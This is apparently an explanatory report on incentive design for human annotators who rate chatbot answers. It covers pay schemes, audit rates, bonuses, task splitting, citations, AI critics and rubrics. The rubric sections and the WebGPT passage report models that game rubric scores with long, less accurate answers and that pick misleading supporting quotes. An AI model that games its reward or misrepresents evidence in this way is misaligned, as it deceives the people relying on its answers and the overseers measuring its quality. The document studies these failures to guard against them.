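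The argument covers every rule that calculates pay from the annotators' reports alone and doesn't require the buyer to know beforehand how careful judgments are distributed. Suppose a feature that takes no effort to check happens to produce the same pattern of agreement as careful judgments. Reports based on the feature would then have to earn the same amount as careful ones, because pay depends only on the reports. For any such rule, there are therefore situations in which every annotator would be better off using the feature than working carefully.

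Honest work can remain stable despite the theorem, because someone who follows length while everybody else reads carefully will often disagree with them. In the invented project, a careful annotator and one who follows length score only 0.06 when paired. But if annotators are paired at random and more than about a fifth of them follow length, a newcomer scores higher by following length too, even before counting the time saved. Annotators can settle on this shortcut without conspiring, because length and formatting are the first things anyone notices about a chatbot's answer.

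Gao and colleagues cite several peer prediction experiments in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

Gao and colleagues propose ignoring peers altogether. With some probability, a trusted expert also judges the item, and the annotator's reward depends on matching the expert. Otherwise the annotator gets a fixed amount. They proved that this scheme needs no more expert checks than combining expert checks with peer prediction, even though the combination seems to use more information. The proof covers every peer prediction rule of this kind that they knew of. The simpler scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because careful work is each annotator's best choice whatever the others do.

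Adding peer prediction to expert checks makes things worse. On its own, an expert check only has to outweigh the effort one person saves by taking a shortcut. When the unchecked items pay for agreement with peers, the check also has to outweigh what that person would lose by leaving a group that follows the shortcut.

Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checks as wasteful because a buyer can verify only a tiny fraction of a large order. But their own rule works only if annotators have no feature they can agree on with little effort, and people comparing chatbot answers clearly have one. Gao and colleagues' assumptions are more realistic for this kind of work. They proved that their scheme needs no more checks than one that combines checks with rewards for agreement, but it may still need many. They report that a grading system of this type worked well in a large class over three years.

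Occasional checks can motivate an annotator to work carefully, even when they are too few to measure how careful that person is. An annotator who doesn't mind risk responds to the average reward for careful work, which can be high even if checks are rare and each one is noisy. A vendor deciding whom to dismiss needs a reliable estimate for each person, which takes hundreds of checks.

Two of Gao and colleagues' assumptions may not hold in a commercial project. They treated rewards as free to the buyer, which is true of grades but not of wages. They also assumed that the expert's judgment is unbiased and closer to careful work than to a feature annotators can check with little effort, such as length. An expert with three minutes per pair may also favor the longer answer, and annotators who pick it without reading would then match the expert more often than those who read both.

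## Setting pay and audits

Once a lab knows what its checks can detect, it has to decide how often to run them and how much of an annotator's pay should depend on the results.

### Hourly pay or piece rates

Hourly pay is the safer starting point when a buyer can't measure some important quality, because it doesn't make one part of the job pay better than another. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared three ways of paying 356 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers looked at graphs of a star's brightness and marked dips that might mean a planet was passing in front of it. The researchers had added simulated planets to some graphs, so they knew the right answers, but they never paid for accuracy. They randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per mark or per minute.

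| | Paid per graph | Paid per mark | Paid per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 3.3 cents | 2.0 cents | 8 cents |
| Average hourly earnings | $5.58 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| Seconds per graph | 21 | 28 | 35 |
| Marks per graph | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Share of marks that were correct | 66.0% | 63.5% | 71.3% |
| Share of simulated dips found | 45.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than those paid per graph. They found more dips and made fewer false marks, but each graph cost about 40% more. Workers paid per mark reported more planets that weren't there, but on the hardest graphs they also found more dips than those paid per graph. A vendor that pays annotators for each factual error they report should likewise expect false alarms, though these may be acceptable if missing an error is much worse.

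The hourly wage, paid by the minute, worked partly because the researchers ended any session after three minutes without activity. Even so, workers paid this way were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the other two groups.

A guaranteed wage can also reduce effort. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread short articles, each with 20 inserted spelling mistakes. Every worker earned at least 50 cents. The researchers promised some workers this amount for finding a single mistake and didn't tell others what standard they had to meet. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than those without it. Buyers on Mechanical Turk can reject work and pay nothing, so workers without the guarantee were probably trying to avoid rejection.

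Hourly pay therefore needs a minimum standard. A quota of items per hour brings back the pressure to rush, while a modest pass rate on fact checks still gives annotators a reason to open the syllabus. A piece rate makes more sense when software can check everything the buyer cares about, because rushed work then earns nothing.

### Whether to add a bonus

Ho and colleagues also tested bonuses in the proofreading experiment. Workers who could earn an extra $1 by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found caught 1.3 more mistakes than workers without a bonus. Paying everyone the extra $1 unconditionally had about the same effect but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. In a second experiment, where workers judged whether pairs of pictures were identical, a conditional bonus worked better than unconditional pay of the same maximum amount.

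A 5-cent bonus for proofreading had little or no effect, but each additional dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found.

On two other tasks, Ho and colleagues found no clear benefit from a bonus. Workers transcribing handwriting got 95.2% of the words right without one, so they had little room to improve. Workers transcribing heavily accented speech got only 75.4% right, but a bonus didn't help them either. Extra time didn't seem to affect accuracy on these tasks, but in proofreading, workers found 0.42 more mistakes for each extra minute they spent.

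Before offering a bonus, a laboratory can run a small pilot at a fixed wage and see whether annotators who take longer find more of the errors that experts have identified. If they don't, the annotators may need better tools or more expertise. Slow workers may differ from fast ones in other ways, so randomly giving some annotators more time is a better test.

Earlier experiments on pay tested different things, so their results can seem to disagree. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment by Mason and Watts in which a higher fixed payment per task led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Workers also put in more effort when they had to finish a bundle of tasks to get paid. Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial and social incentive schemes, and the two that improved quality both made pay depend on other workers' answers. Their ordinary performance bonuses did little,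 but Ho and colleagues point out that these were only 3 cents on top of 30.

Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) that the size of a bonus by itself affected neither quality nor effort. Changing the bonus between tasks affected both, and a cut led to worse work. All their bonuses were at least four times the base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' full effort. A vendor that cuts a bonus during a project can expect quality to fall, even if the lower bonus would have been adequate from the start.

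These studies differ in how much they reveal about drift. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy that nobody paid for, as did Mason and Watts when they varied the fixed payment. Ho and colleagues paid bonuses for the same quality they measured, so their results show that a bonus can improve the quality it rewards, but don't show what workers neglect to earn it. A laboratory that adds a bonus for factual accuracy should therefore keep auditing something the bonus doesn't cover, such as whether annotators still notice false confidence.

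### What the bonus should depend on

Vendors often pay a fixed bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, but they could instead pay a bonus that rises linearly with the score. Suppose an expert audits 30 of an annotator's items. One contract pays $60 if at least 27 pass, and the other pays $2 for each item that passes. The table shows how much an annotator gains on average by becoming more careful.

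| Improvement in the annotator's pass rate | Average gain, $60 at the threshold | Average gain, $2 per item |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 70% | $0.54 | $6 |
| From 85% to 95% | $37 | $6 |

Like the pass mark in Chicago's schools, the threshold has little effect on people far below it. Ho and colleagues found that proofreaders improved by about the same amount whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found. When they had to find all of them, the improvement was no longer clear, perhaps because some gave up. A threshold can therefore work if most annotators can realistically reach it.

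*How Humans Help LLMs* gives a mathematical reason to prefer the linear bonus. It compares the buyer's profit under each contract with the profit in an ideal case where the buyer can see exactly how careful the annotator was. If the buyer checks n items, the shortfall from the ideal profit is proportional to 1/n under the best linear bonus and to 1/√(n log n) under the best two-level bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 reduces the shortfall to a quarter of its earlier size with the linear bonus, but only to about 44% with the two-level one. No contract can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/n.

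The difference comes from risk. With a linear bonus, good and bad luck on individual items largely cancel out as the number of checks grows, whereas a single item can decide the whole payment with a two-level bonus. Extra care improves the annotator's chances only near the threshold, so the annotator aims slightly above it and may still lose the whole payment through bad luck. Annotators who dislike this risk want higher pay to accept it. If annotators didn't mind risk, a linear bonus would reach the ideal with any number of checks.

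The formulas show how fast the shortfall shrinks but not its size in dollars, and they don't cover drift from one quality to another.

An annotator may have to check several facts in one answer, and some checks fail to settle the question. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, model this problem as a teacher grading a student. The student can work on any of several yes-or-no questions. Working on a question takes effort c and reveals the answer with probability p; otherwise the student learns nothing. The teacher sees only the answers, so the student can guess.

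The maximum reward for one question must be at least 2c/p, where c is the value of the time spent looking up the answer and p is the chance that the lookup settles the question. The cheapest rule pays this maximum for a right answer, half of it for "I don't know", and nothing for a wrong answer. If a lookup takes $3.33 worth of time and succeeds 60% of the time, the payments are $11.11, $5.56 and nothing. Guessing then earns $5.56 on average, the same as "I don't know", so an annotator who finds nothing has no reason to pretend otherwise. Looking up the fact also earns $5.56 on average after subtracting the value of the time, so a slightly higher payment makes the work worthwhile. If a lookup succeeds only 20% of the time, the maximum reward has to be $33.33.

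Hartline and colleagues consider two simple rules for scoring a student on several questions. One adds up the scores for each question and limits the total to a fixed range. It works well when effort usually reveals the answers, because the total is then predictable and seldom hits the limits. The other pays the full amount only if the student gets enough answers right and none wrong. This can work better when answers are hard to find, because rewarding each one would exceed the budget.

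They prove that the better of these rules always achieves at least 1/1,091 of the best possible value. This is impressive because finding the exact best rule is computationally intractable, but the guarantee is far too weak to use for setting pay. The reasoning still suggests scoring each fact separately when annotators can usually look it up. The buyer also has to be able to learn the right answers, which excludes most questions about whether advice will help in the long run.

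### How often to audit

An audit has to make skipping the work cost more, on average, than it saves. Suppose that checking a study plan's facts takes 10 minutes and the annotator's time is worth $20 an hour, so skipping the check saves $3.33. If skipping leaves an error that an auditor would detect 30% of the time, and a detected error costs the annotator $50, the required audit rate is

3.33 / (0.30 × 50) = 22%

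At this rate, an annotator who cares only about money is indifferent between checking and skipping, so the laboratory should audit slightly more often. But a lower rate may be enough in practice, because many people would do some checking anyway.

The rate rises quickly when errors are harder to find. A hurried auditor might notice only half of them, which reduces the 30% to 15%.

| Chance that skipping leaves an error the auditor finds | Audit rate, $50 penalty | Audit rate, $100 penalty |
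|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 11% |
| 15% | 44% | 22% |
| 10% | 67% | 33% |
| 5% | Impossible | 67% |

The last row is realistic for judgments such as whether an assurance was too confident. Experts may disagree about these judgments, so an audit rarely finds a clear error. Even auditing every item wouldn't make a $50 penalty large enough. For these judgments, the buyer has to rely mainly on hourly pay, enough time and annotators who care about the answer.

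Careful annotators make mistakes too. Suppose auditors find an error in 5% of carefully checked items and 30% of items where the annotator skipped the check. Skipping then raises the chance that an audit finds an error by 25 percentage points, and the required audit rate rises to 27%. A careful annotator now loses an average of $0.67 per item to penalties, and pay has to make up for this or careful people will leave.

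Audits are also expensive. If an expert earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each audit, auditing 22% of items adds an average of $2.22 per item. Auditing 67% adds $6.67, twice what the annotator earns for the fact check.

With a larger penalty, the buyer needs fewer audits, but the current $50 is already two and a half hours' pay. The buyer could instead offer a $50 bonus for each audited item without an error, which gives the same incentive at an average cost of about $11 per item. The buyer can recover some of that cost by lowering base pay, but the annotator's income then depends more on which items the auditor picks.

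When another check improves, a laboratory should also reconsider where its auditors spend their time. Li and Yang describe a cashier who must scan items quickly and be friendly to customers. In their simulation, better scanner data makes the cashier less willing to neglect scanning, so the shop should move its resources toward customer feedback. Similarly, a vendor that starts checking formats with software should spend the saved time auditing facts, not producing more detailed formatting scores.

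Li and Yang also show that evaluating people in groups is better when monitoring is expensive enough. A vendor could audit a sample of a team's work and give the whole team a bonus based on the result. This needs fewer categories of performance than rating each person separately, but members of a large team of strangers may leave the careful work to each other.

### What to tell annotators about the checks

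Hiding what an auditor will check can lead annotators to spread their effort across more qualities, but only if there are enough audits. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with police patrols. If there are very few officers, announcing their locations may be best, because drivers will at least slow down on those roads. With enough officers, keeping their locations secret can slow traffic everywhere. For the same reason, Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning difficult.

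Suppose the ten-minute check in the earlier audit example covers five facts at two minutes each, and skipping any one of them leaves a detectable error 6% of the time. With a $50 penalty, the auditor must check each fact in at least 22% of items to make the annotator's effort worthwhile.

If the laboratory can run 50 fact audits per 100 items and spreads them evenly, it checks each of the five facts in 10% of items, and the annotator gains by looking up none of them. If it announces that it will audit only two of the facts, it can check each of those in 25% of items, and the annotator will look up both. With 120 fact audits per 100 items, it can check each fact in 24% of items without revealing which ones it will check in any given item. The annotator then has a reason to look up all five.

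Unannounced checks have also improved ordinary work. *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?* (2024) examines surprise classroom visits in public schools in Washington, D.C. More intensive monitoring led teachers to use more individualized instruction and emphasize higher-level learning. When teachers weren't monitored, their students had lower test scores and more suspensions. However, an auditor who checks one date sees much less of what matters than an observer who watches a whole lesson.

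Another option is to keep secret how much each task counts toward pay. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier but whose employer doesn't. Suppose an annotator has six hours to divide between checking facts and checking whether an answer represents its sources correctly. If each hour on either task pays $10, the annotator can earn $60 by spending all six on the easier one.

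Now suppose the vendor will toss a coin at the end and pay $20 for each hour's worth of results on the chosen task and nothing for the other. Six hours on one task earn either $120 or nothing, while three hours on each earn $60 for certain, so an annotator who dislikes risk will do some of both. Ederer and colleagues show that in some circumstances this works better than any disclosed scheme, but it exposes the worker to more risk. Secret weights also require a usable measure of both tasks, so they can't protect a quality that nobody checks, and they do little to change the behavior of annotators who don't mind risk.

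Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed another way to prevent coaching, which is to use new tests each time and pay teachers according to how their students rank against similar students elsewhere. Old tests are then no longer a good guide to the next one. Because pay depends on rank, the tests also don't have to be equally hard, and making them so usually requires repeating some questions or formats.

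A vendor could write a fresh set of planted errors every month and rank annotators against others who judged similar items. Annotators couldn't prepare by memorizing last month's errors, but they would have less reason to help each other. If they all became equally careless, the ranks wouldn't change, so the laboratory would still need an absolute measure of quality.

These theories mostly leave out a drawback of secrecy, which is that uncertainty may drive away the people who worry most about doing the job well. The union's survey showed that many annotators already find vendors' requirements unclear. In the planet experiment, about a fifth of the reasons workers gave for stopping concerned the quality of their work or the risk of rejection. One worker would have continued but didn't want to lose the payment for misunderstanding the task.

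Some vagueness can increase effort. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, workers who had to find 25% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.9 more mistakes than workers who had to find five. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two requirements were almost the same, but the workers didn't know that and may have overestimated what they needed to find. This was a short job, however, and people whose livelihood depends on a vague standard may react differently.

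A reasonable compromise is to tell annotators which qualities count, how often audits happen, the penalty for an error and how to appeal, but not which items or facts the auditor will check. They can then learn what good work is without knowing where they can safely skip it. If the vendor draws the weights at random, it should publish the possible weights beforehand and the result afterward, so annotators can see that nobody chose the weights to reduce their pay.

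### How long to commit to an annotator

Few annotators could pay a $50 fine, but losing future work can serve as the penalty instead. Suppose an annotator earns $5 an hour more on this project than elsewhere and expects ten more hours of work. Losing the project would then cost the annotator $50, the same as the penalty in the audit example. Economists call pay set above the going rate to make losing a job costly an efficiency wage. The extra $5 an hour adds only $0.83 to the cost of a ten-minute check, far less than a $50 bonus for each successful audit, because the same future income is at stake on every item.

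The incentive to check disappears as the project ends. With two hours left, dismissal costs an annotator only $10. Even if the vendor audits every item, skipping a check then costs the annotator $3 on average and saves $3.33. A project that lasts only a few days has this problem from the start. A vendor can reduce it by promising careful annotators priority for the next project, but only if a next project is likely enough for them to believe the promise.

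The vendor can also hold back part of the pay until the audits are finished. With $50 held back, the annotator has a reason to check facts until the last day, and the auditor has time for a more thorough review. But the annotator has to trust the vendor, which saves money each time it finds fault. A fair contract would give the vendor a deadline to identify a specific error or release the money, and would let someone independent decide disputes. Annotators who need the money immediately may still turn the job down.

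A long commitment shouldn't guarantee work regardless of quality, because Ho and colleagues' proofreaders did less when their pay was almost certain. But dismissing people after one error would be too harsh. With a 27% audit rate and a 5% chance of an error in careful work, about 55% of careful annotators would lose their jobs within 60 items. If the vendor waits for a third error, it dismisses about 5% of careful annotators and 87% of those who always skip the check. Annotators who skip the check only occasionally will usually keep their jobs under this rule, so the vendor may also need a smaller penalty for each error.

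## Dividing and assisting the work so that hard qualities get checked

Besides improving pay and audits, a buyer can change the annotator's job itself by dividing it between people or making its difficult parts easier to check.

### Two workers, many tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom extended their model to two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. The employer decides who does each task and sets its bonus. Every task has its own measure, and some measures are noisier than others.

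Their Proposition 5 is that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task by paying both a bonus on it. The employer has to compensate a worker for the risk in a bonus even when the worker does only half the task. If two people share ten similar tasks, the employer can give each five instead. Both work as long as before, but the employer pays for the risk on each task only once. An annotator and a reviewer can still read the same item, because the reviewer measures the annotator's work and doesn't share the task.

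Proposition 6 is about which tasks belong together. If one worker puts in more total effort than the other, that worker should get all the tasks that are easiest to monitor, and the other should get the hardest. Holmstrom and Milgrom rank tasks by

σ² / (μ′²t)

where σ² is the noise in the task's measure, μ′ is how much the measure rises with a little more effort, and t is the effort the task needs. A high value means that the task is hard to monitor. They also prove that an unequal division is best even though the workers are identical. The person with the hard-to-monitor tasks works less and gets smaller bonuses.

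The reason is the cost of risk, which was ½rσ²α² in the earlier formula. Suppose r is 1, the format score has a noise variance of 1, and the fact score has a variance of 9. One annotator needs a bonus of 2 to work long hours, while a colleague works shorter hours for a bonus of 1. If the first annotator works on format and the colleague works on facts, the cost of risk is 2 + 4.5, or 6.5. If they swap, it is 18 + 0.5, or 18.5.

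For study plans, the division could look like this:

| | Format job | Judgment job |
|---|---|---|
| Qualities | Length, layout, following instructions | Facts, candor, likely consequences for the student |
| Pay | Per accepted item | Fixed hourly wage |
| Time limit per item | Unnecessary, since slow work earns less | None |
| Main check | Software and gold questions | Expert audits of a sample |

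The fixed wage for the second job follows from Proposition 1 if the buyer has no usable measure of candor or consequences. Proposition 6 supports only weaker bonuses for that job, because it assumes that every task has some usable measure.

### When splitting the job doesn't help

Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can group tasks. It also assumes that the errors in different measures are unrelated, that workers keep the same tasks forever, and that an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of any other. They warn that speed and quality may be impossible to separate, because "the worker might always be able to substitute speed for attention to details." For example, an annotator in the judgment job can still rush a fact check if the vendor sets an hourly quota.

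Whether to split the tasks between specialists can depend on how annotators tire. In the earlier worked example, continuing with the same task is more tiring than switching to the other. For the buyer who values facts twice as much as format, two annotators who each do both tasks on a fixed wage create a surplus of 24, while a format specialist with the best bonus and a fact specialist on a fixed wage create only 18.5. If annotators have a single pool of attention, as in Proposition 1, splitting is better because a format bonus then increases format work without reducing fact-checking. A buyer can find out which case applies by trying both arrangements on a small batch.

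Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, modeled workers who learn after signing a contract which efforts raise their score most. Narrow jobs limit how much workers can exploit this knowledge, but each additional worker needs a minimum payment. Broad jobs become more attractive when workers have their own standards of good work and, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom, when tasks are closer substitutes. A laboratory that has found accountants who can't stand a wrong syllabus therefore has less reason to split their job.

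Some projects instead divide the work among annotators, reviewers and auditors. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators who described videos got base pay and a bonus for correct work. Reviewers got a bonus for fixing annotators' mistakes and a penalty for wrong corrections, and auditors checked reviewers at random. This gives reviewers a reason to look for the mistakes that are quickest to find, so they too can drift toward easy-to-verify work. Training the annotators was the project's largest cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos.

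### Answers that come with evidence

A laboratory can make fact-checking easier by having the chatbot show where its claims come from. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) did this early on by training versions of GPT-3 to search the web and quote passages in support of their answers. Contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were and how well the sources supported each claim, then compared the answers, without having to research each topic themselves. They earned an hourly wage and took about ten minutes per comparison. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

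Nakano and colleagues warned that this procedure rewards a model for choosing passages that annotators will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. An annotator who reads only the quoted passage can't detect the misrepresentation, so the instructions could include one quick search for evidence against the most important claim.

Citations also make answers more persuasive even when people don't check them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rated their trust in its answers. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random ones taken from other people's questions, although valid citations earned more trust. They checked the citations in fewer than 10% of the answers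 that had any. Nobody paid them to check, so annotators would probably check more often, but the voters in the data that Miroyan and colleagues analyzed also favored irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

Asking annotators whether each passage supports its claim is therefore safer than asking which answer has better sources. It also makes gold questions easy to create, because software can replace a supporting passage with one from an unrelated answer. An annotator who still marks the claim as supported hasn't read the passage.

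### Written reasons and separate scores

A written reason makes an audit cheaper if it gives the auditor something specific to check, which a reason such as "B is more accurate" does not. An auditor can confirm "A has the exam on June 3, but the exam board's page has June 10" in about a minute, which costs $1 at a wage of $60 an hour, compared with $10 for a ten-minute audit. Auditors still have to read some answers in full to find the errors that annotators miss, because written reasons cover only the errors that annotators report.

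Scoring each quality separately lets the laboratory decide how much each one matters, whereas annotators who make only an overall choice set the weights themselves. But Hosking and colleagues' annotators tended to blame a bad answer for faults it didn't have, and one person giving five scores in a row may do the same. Having different people score format and facts avoids this.

The scores are useful only if the laboratory trains on them. Nakano and colleagues collected ratings of support, relevance and coherence but trained only on the overall comparison. Having the reward model also predict some of the other information didn't significantly improve its accuracy on held-out data. But that accuracy measures how well the model predicts annotators' overall choices, which is the wrong test if those choices give too little weight to facts.

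### Where experts are worth their price

Experts are most useful on items that divide other annotators. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 items from a dataset on anti-immigrant content on TikTok without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3% of the 81 items where the crowd was unanimous, but on only 71.8% of the 39 where it was split. Sending the expert only the split items, about a third of the total, would have uncovered 11 of the 14 disagreements.

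Unanimous agreement among annotators is less reassuring when they are judging chatbot answers. If everyone picks the tidier of two study plans, the pair never reaches an expert. A laboratory should also send experts a random sample of unanimous items, and rely more on that sample when annotators have little time.

### AI tools that point out possible errors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, showed that a model could help people find mistakes in another model's work. At OpenAI, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques. The critic caught many more of these bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working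 with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

They then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference is because the critic had picked out suspicious answers, which is also useful to a laboratory deciding what to recheck.

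Newer experiments show that an AI assistant can also make people worse at catching its errors. Jain and colleagues had raters check sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence, and varied how much of its output they saw. Raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw only search results and quoted evidence. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did not do significantly better than raters working alone, because they followed the AI when it was wrong. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

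Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a similar problem on a much wider range of work. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. On items the AI model got wrong, the majority of three unassisted people was right 36.7% of the time. When people saw up to three candidate answers from the model, with a reason for each, that figure fell to 20.6%. Accuracy rose on items the model got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison between assisted and unassisted people wasn't a randomized experiment, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that were hard for AI. But a second form of assistance, which split each item into smaller questions, led to a similar drop.

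A smaller study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found that showing people two AI suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but didn't significantly help when it was wrong.

A vendor should therefore show annotators the evidence an AI tool has found but hide the tool's verdict, at least until they have recorded their own. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people overrelied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its advice. The vendor should also keep testing some annotators without the tool, since it may stop helping as they improve.

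### What rubrics make payable, and what they leave out

A rubric puts an expert's judgment in a form that a buyer can check. If an accountant says only that a study plan feels irresponsible, the buyer has little to check. But another accountant can review the criterion "warns that four hours a week is probably too little", and a grader who isn't an accountant can apply it. Reuse also makes rubrics cheap. If an expert paid $150 an hour spends two hours writing a rubric that is used to grade 1,000 answers, the expert's time costs 30 cents an answer.

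It is much easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analyzed nearly 13,000 rubric criteria at Scale AI. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Those that require verified correctness or the absence of something bad carried 8.6%. These rubrics came from a collection generated with AI, but the shares were also unbalanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, in HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians.

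Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a small language model against medical rubrics, with a strong AI model as the grader. Three leading AI models then compared its answers from before and after training. When they used the rubrics, they rated the trained version better on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubrics they rated the untrained version better on 78.4%. The answers after training were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

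*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar failure to the way rubrics add up points. The points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a chatbot in training does best by meeting the easy ones, just as an annotator paid per item does best by choosing quick items. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, written by physicians, for whether the answer got the main decision right. The trained model answered a message that said only "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

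The accountant's rubric for the study plan has the same weakness. The overconfident answer A scored 6 points and answer B scored 10. If the accountant adds ten one-point criteria for extras such as sleep advice and links to past papers, and A includes all of them while B includes none, A wins by 16 to 10.

One remedy is to group related criteria and award their points only if the answer meets all of them. If the criteria for the syllabus and for not promising a pass are grouped this way, A's score falls to 12. That is still more than B's 10, so the accountant also has to reduce the points for extras or make a false promise cancel the whole score. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping criteria and adding conditions that void a group raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Cutting the answers' length by 42% made no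 difference.

Both studies used small models, and AI judges instead of doctors. Rubrics also don't always do harm. For writing tasks, the two AI judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* almost always preferred the rubric-trained model's answers, even when the judges weren't shown a rubric. The damage seems greatest when one decision matters far more than everything else in the answer.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes the scoring less predictable but can't protect a quality that has no criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defective rubrics before training. A buyer can do something similar by paying a second expert to write a bad answer that would score well and having the rubric's author fix the flaw it exposes. Paying rubric writers by the hour also helps, because a price per criterion would encourage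 them to add easy ones. After training, experts should compare a sample of answers without looking at the rubric.

### Replacing annotators with AI raters

On questions of fact, AI raters can already be more accurate than paid annotators. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual annotators and 80.6% for their majority vote. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), AI labels matched human coders' labels about as well as the coders' labels matched one another, while crowdworkers' labels matched the coders' less well. On the TikTok data, though, the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of items and with an AI annotator on only 75.8%.

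AI raters trained on human judgments can learn to neglect the same qualities that those judgments neglect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues, without measuring it, that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit human biases. Human and AI judges do share some known biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both, and that reward models favor longer answers.

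AI raters also introduce gaps of their own. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes research in which AI judges penalized expressions of uncertainty and people didn't. A laboratory that switches to AI raters could therefore lose candor that its annotators were still rewarding. Before switching, it can run the earlier regression on the AI rater's choices and compare the weights with those of experts.

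A second AI rater is less of a check than it might seem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In Shi and colleagues' data, errors correlated at 0.60 between two AI models and at 0.41 between a model and a group of people.

People can therefore still improve accuracy if the laboratory knows when to ask them. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was high and sent the other 280 of 1,918 sentences to people. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people also saw the AI's evidence. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences, and some of the people who saw the evidence had already practiced in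 earlier rounds.

Shi and colleagues had less success choosing between human and AI answers. Always choosing correctly would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and other settings. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than using only the more accurate source.

### A division of work for 10,000 comparisons

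Suppose a laboratory wants 10,000 comparisons of study plans that cite their sources. At the earlier contract's rate of $5 per comparison, it would pay annotators $50,000. The following division of the work costs more but assigns someone to check each quality. The times and prices are assumptions that a pilot would have to test.

| Work | Who does it | Amount | Rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
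| Format and instructions | Format annotators | 10,000 pairs, 2 minutes each | $1.50 per accepted pair | $15,000 |
| Finding evidence and recording a hidden verdict | AI tool | 10,000 pairs | $0.20 per pair | $2,000 |
| Facts, candor and likely consequences | Judgment annotators | 10,000 pairs, 12 minutes each | $50 an hour | $100,000 |
| Disputed pairs and a random sample | Accountants | 2,000 pairs, 20 minutes each | $150 an hour | $100,000 |
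| Paid training | 40 judgment annotators | 8 hours each | $50 an hour | $16,000 |
| Total | | | | $233,000 |

The judgment annotators see the evidence but not the AI's verdict. If they and the AI disagree on 1,500 pairs, the accountants review those, along with 500 random pairs from the rest to catch errors that people and AI share. The laboratory combines the separate scores using weights it set in advance. Annotators can only predict the consequences for the student, so judgments made in hindsight would cost extra.

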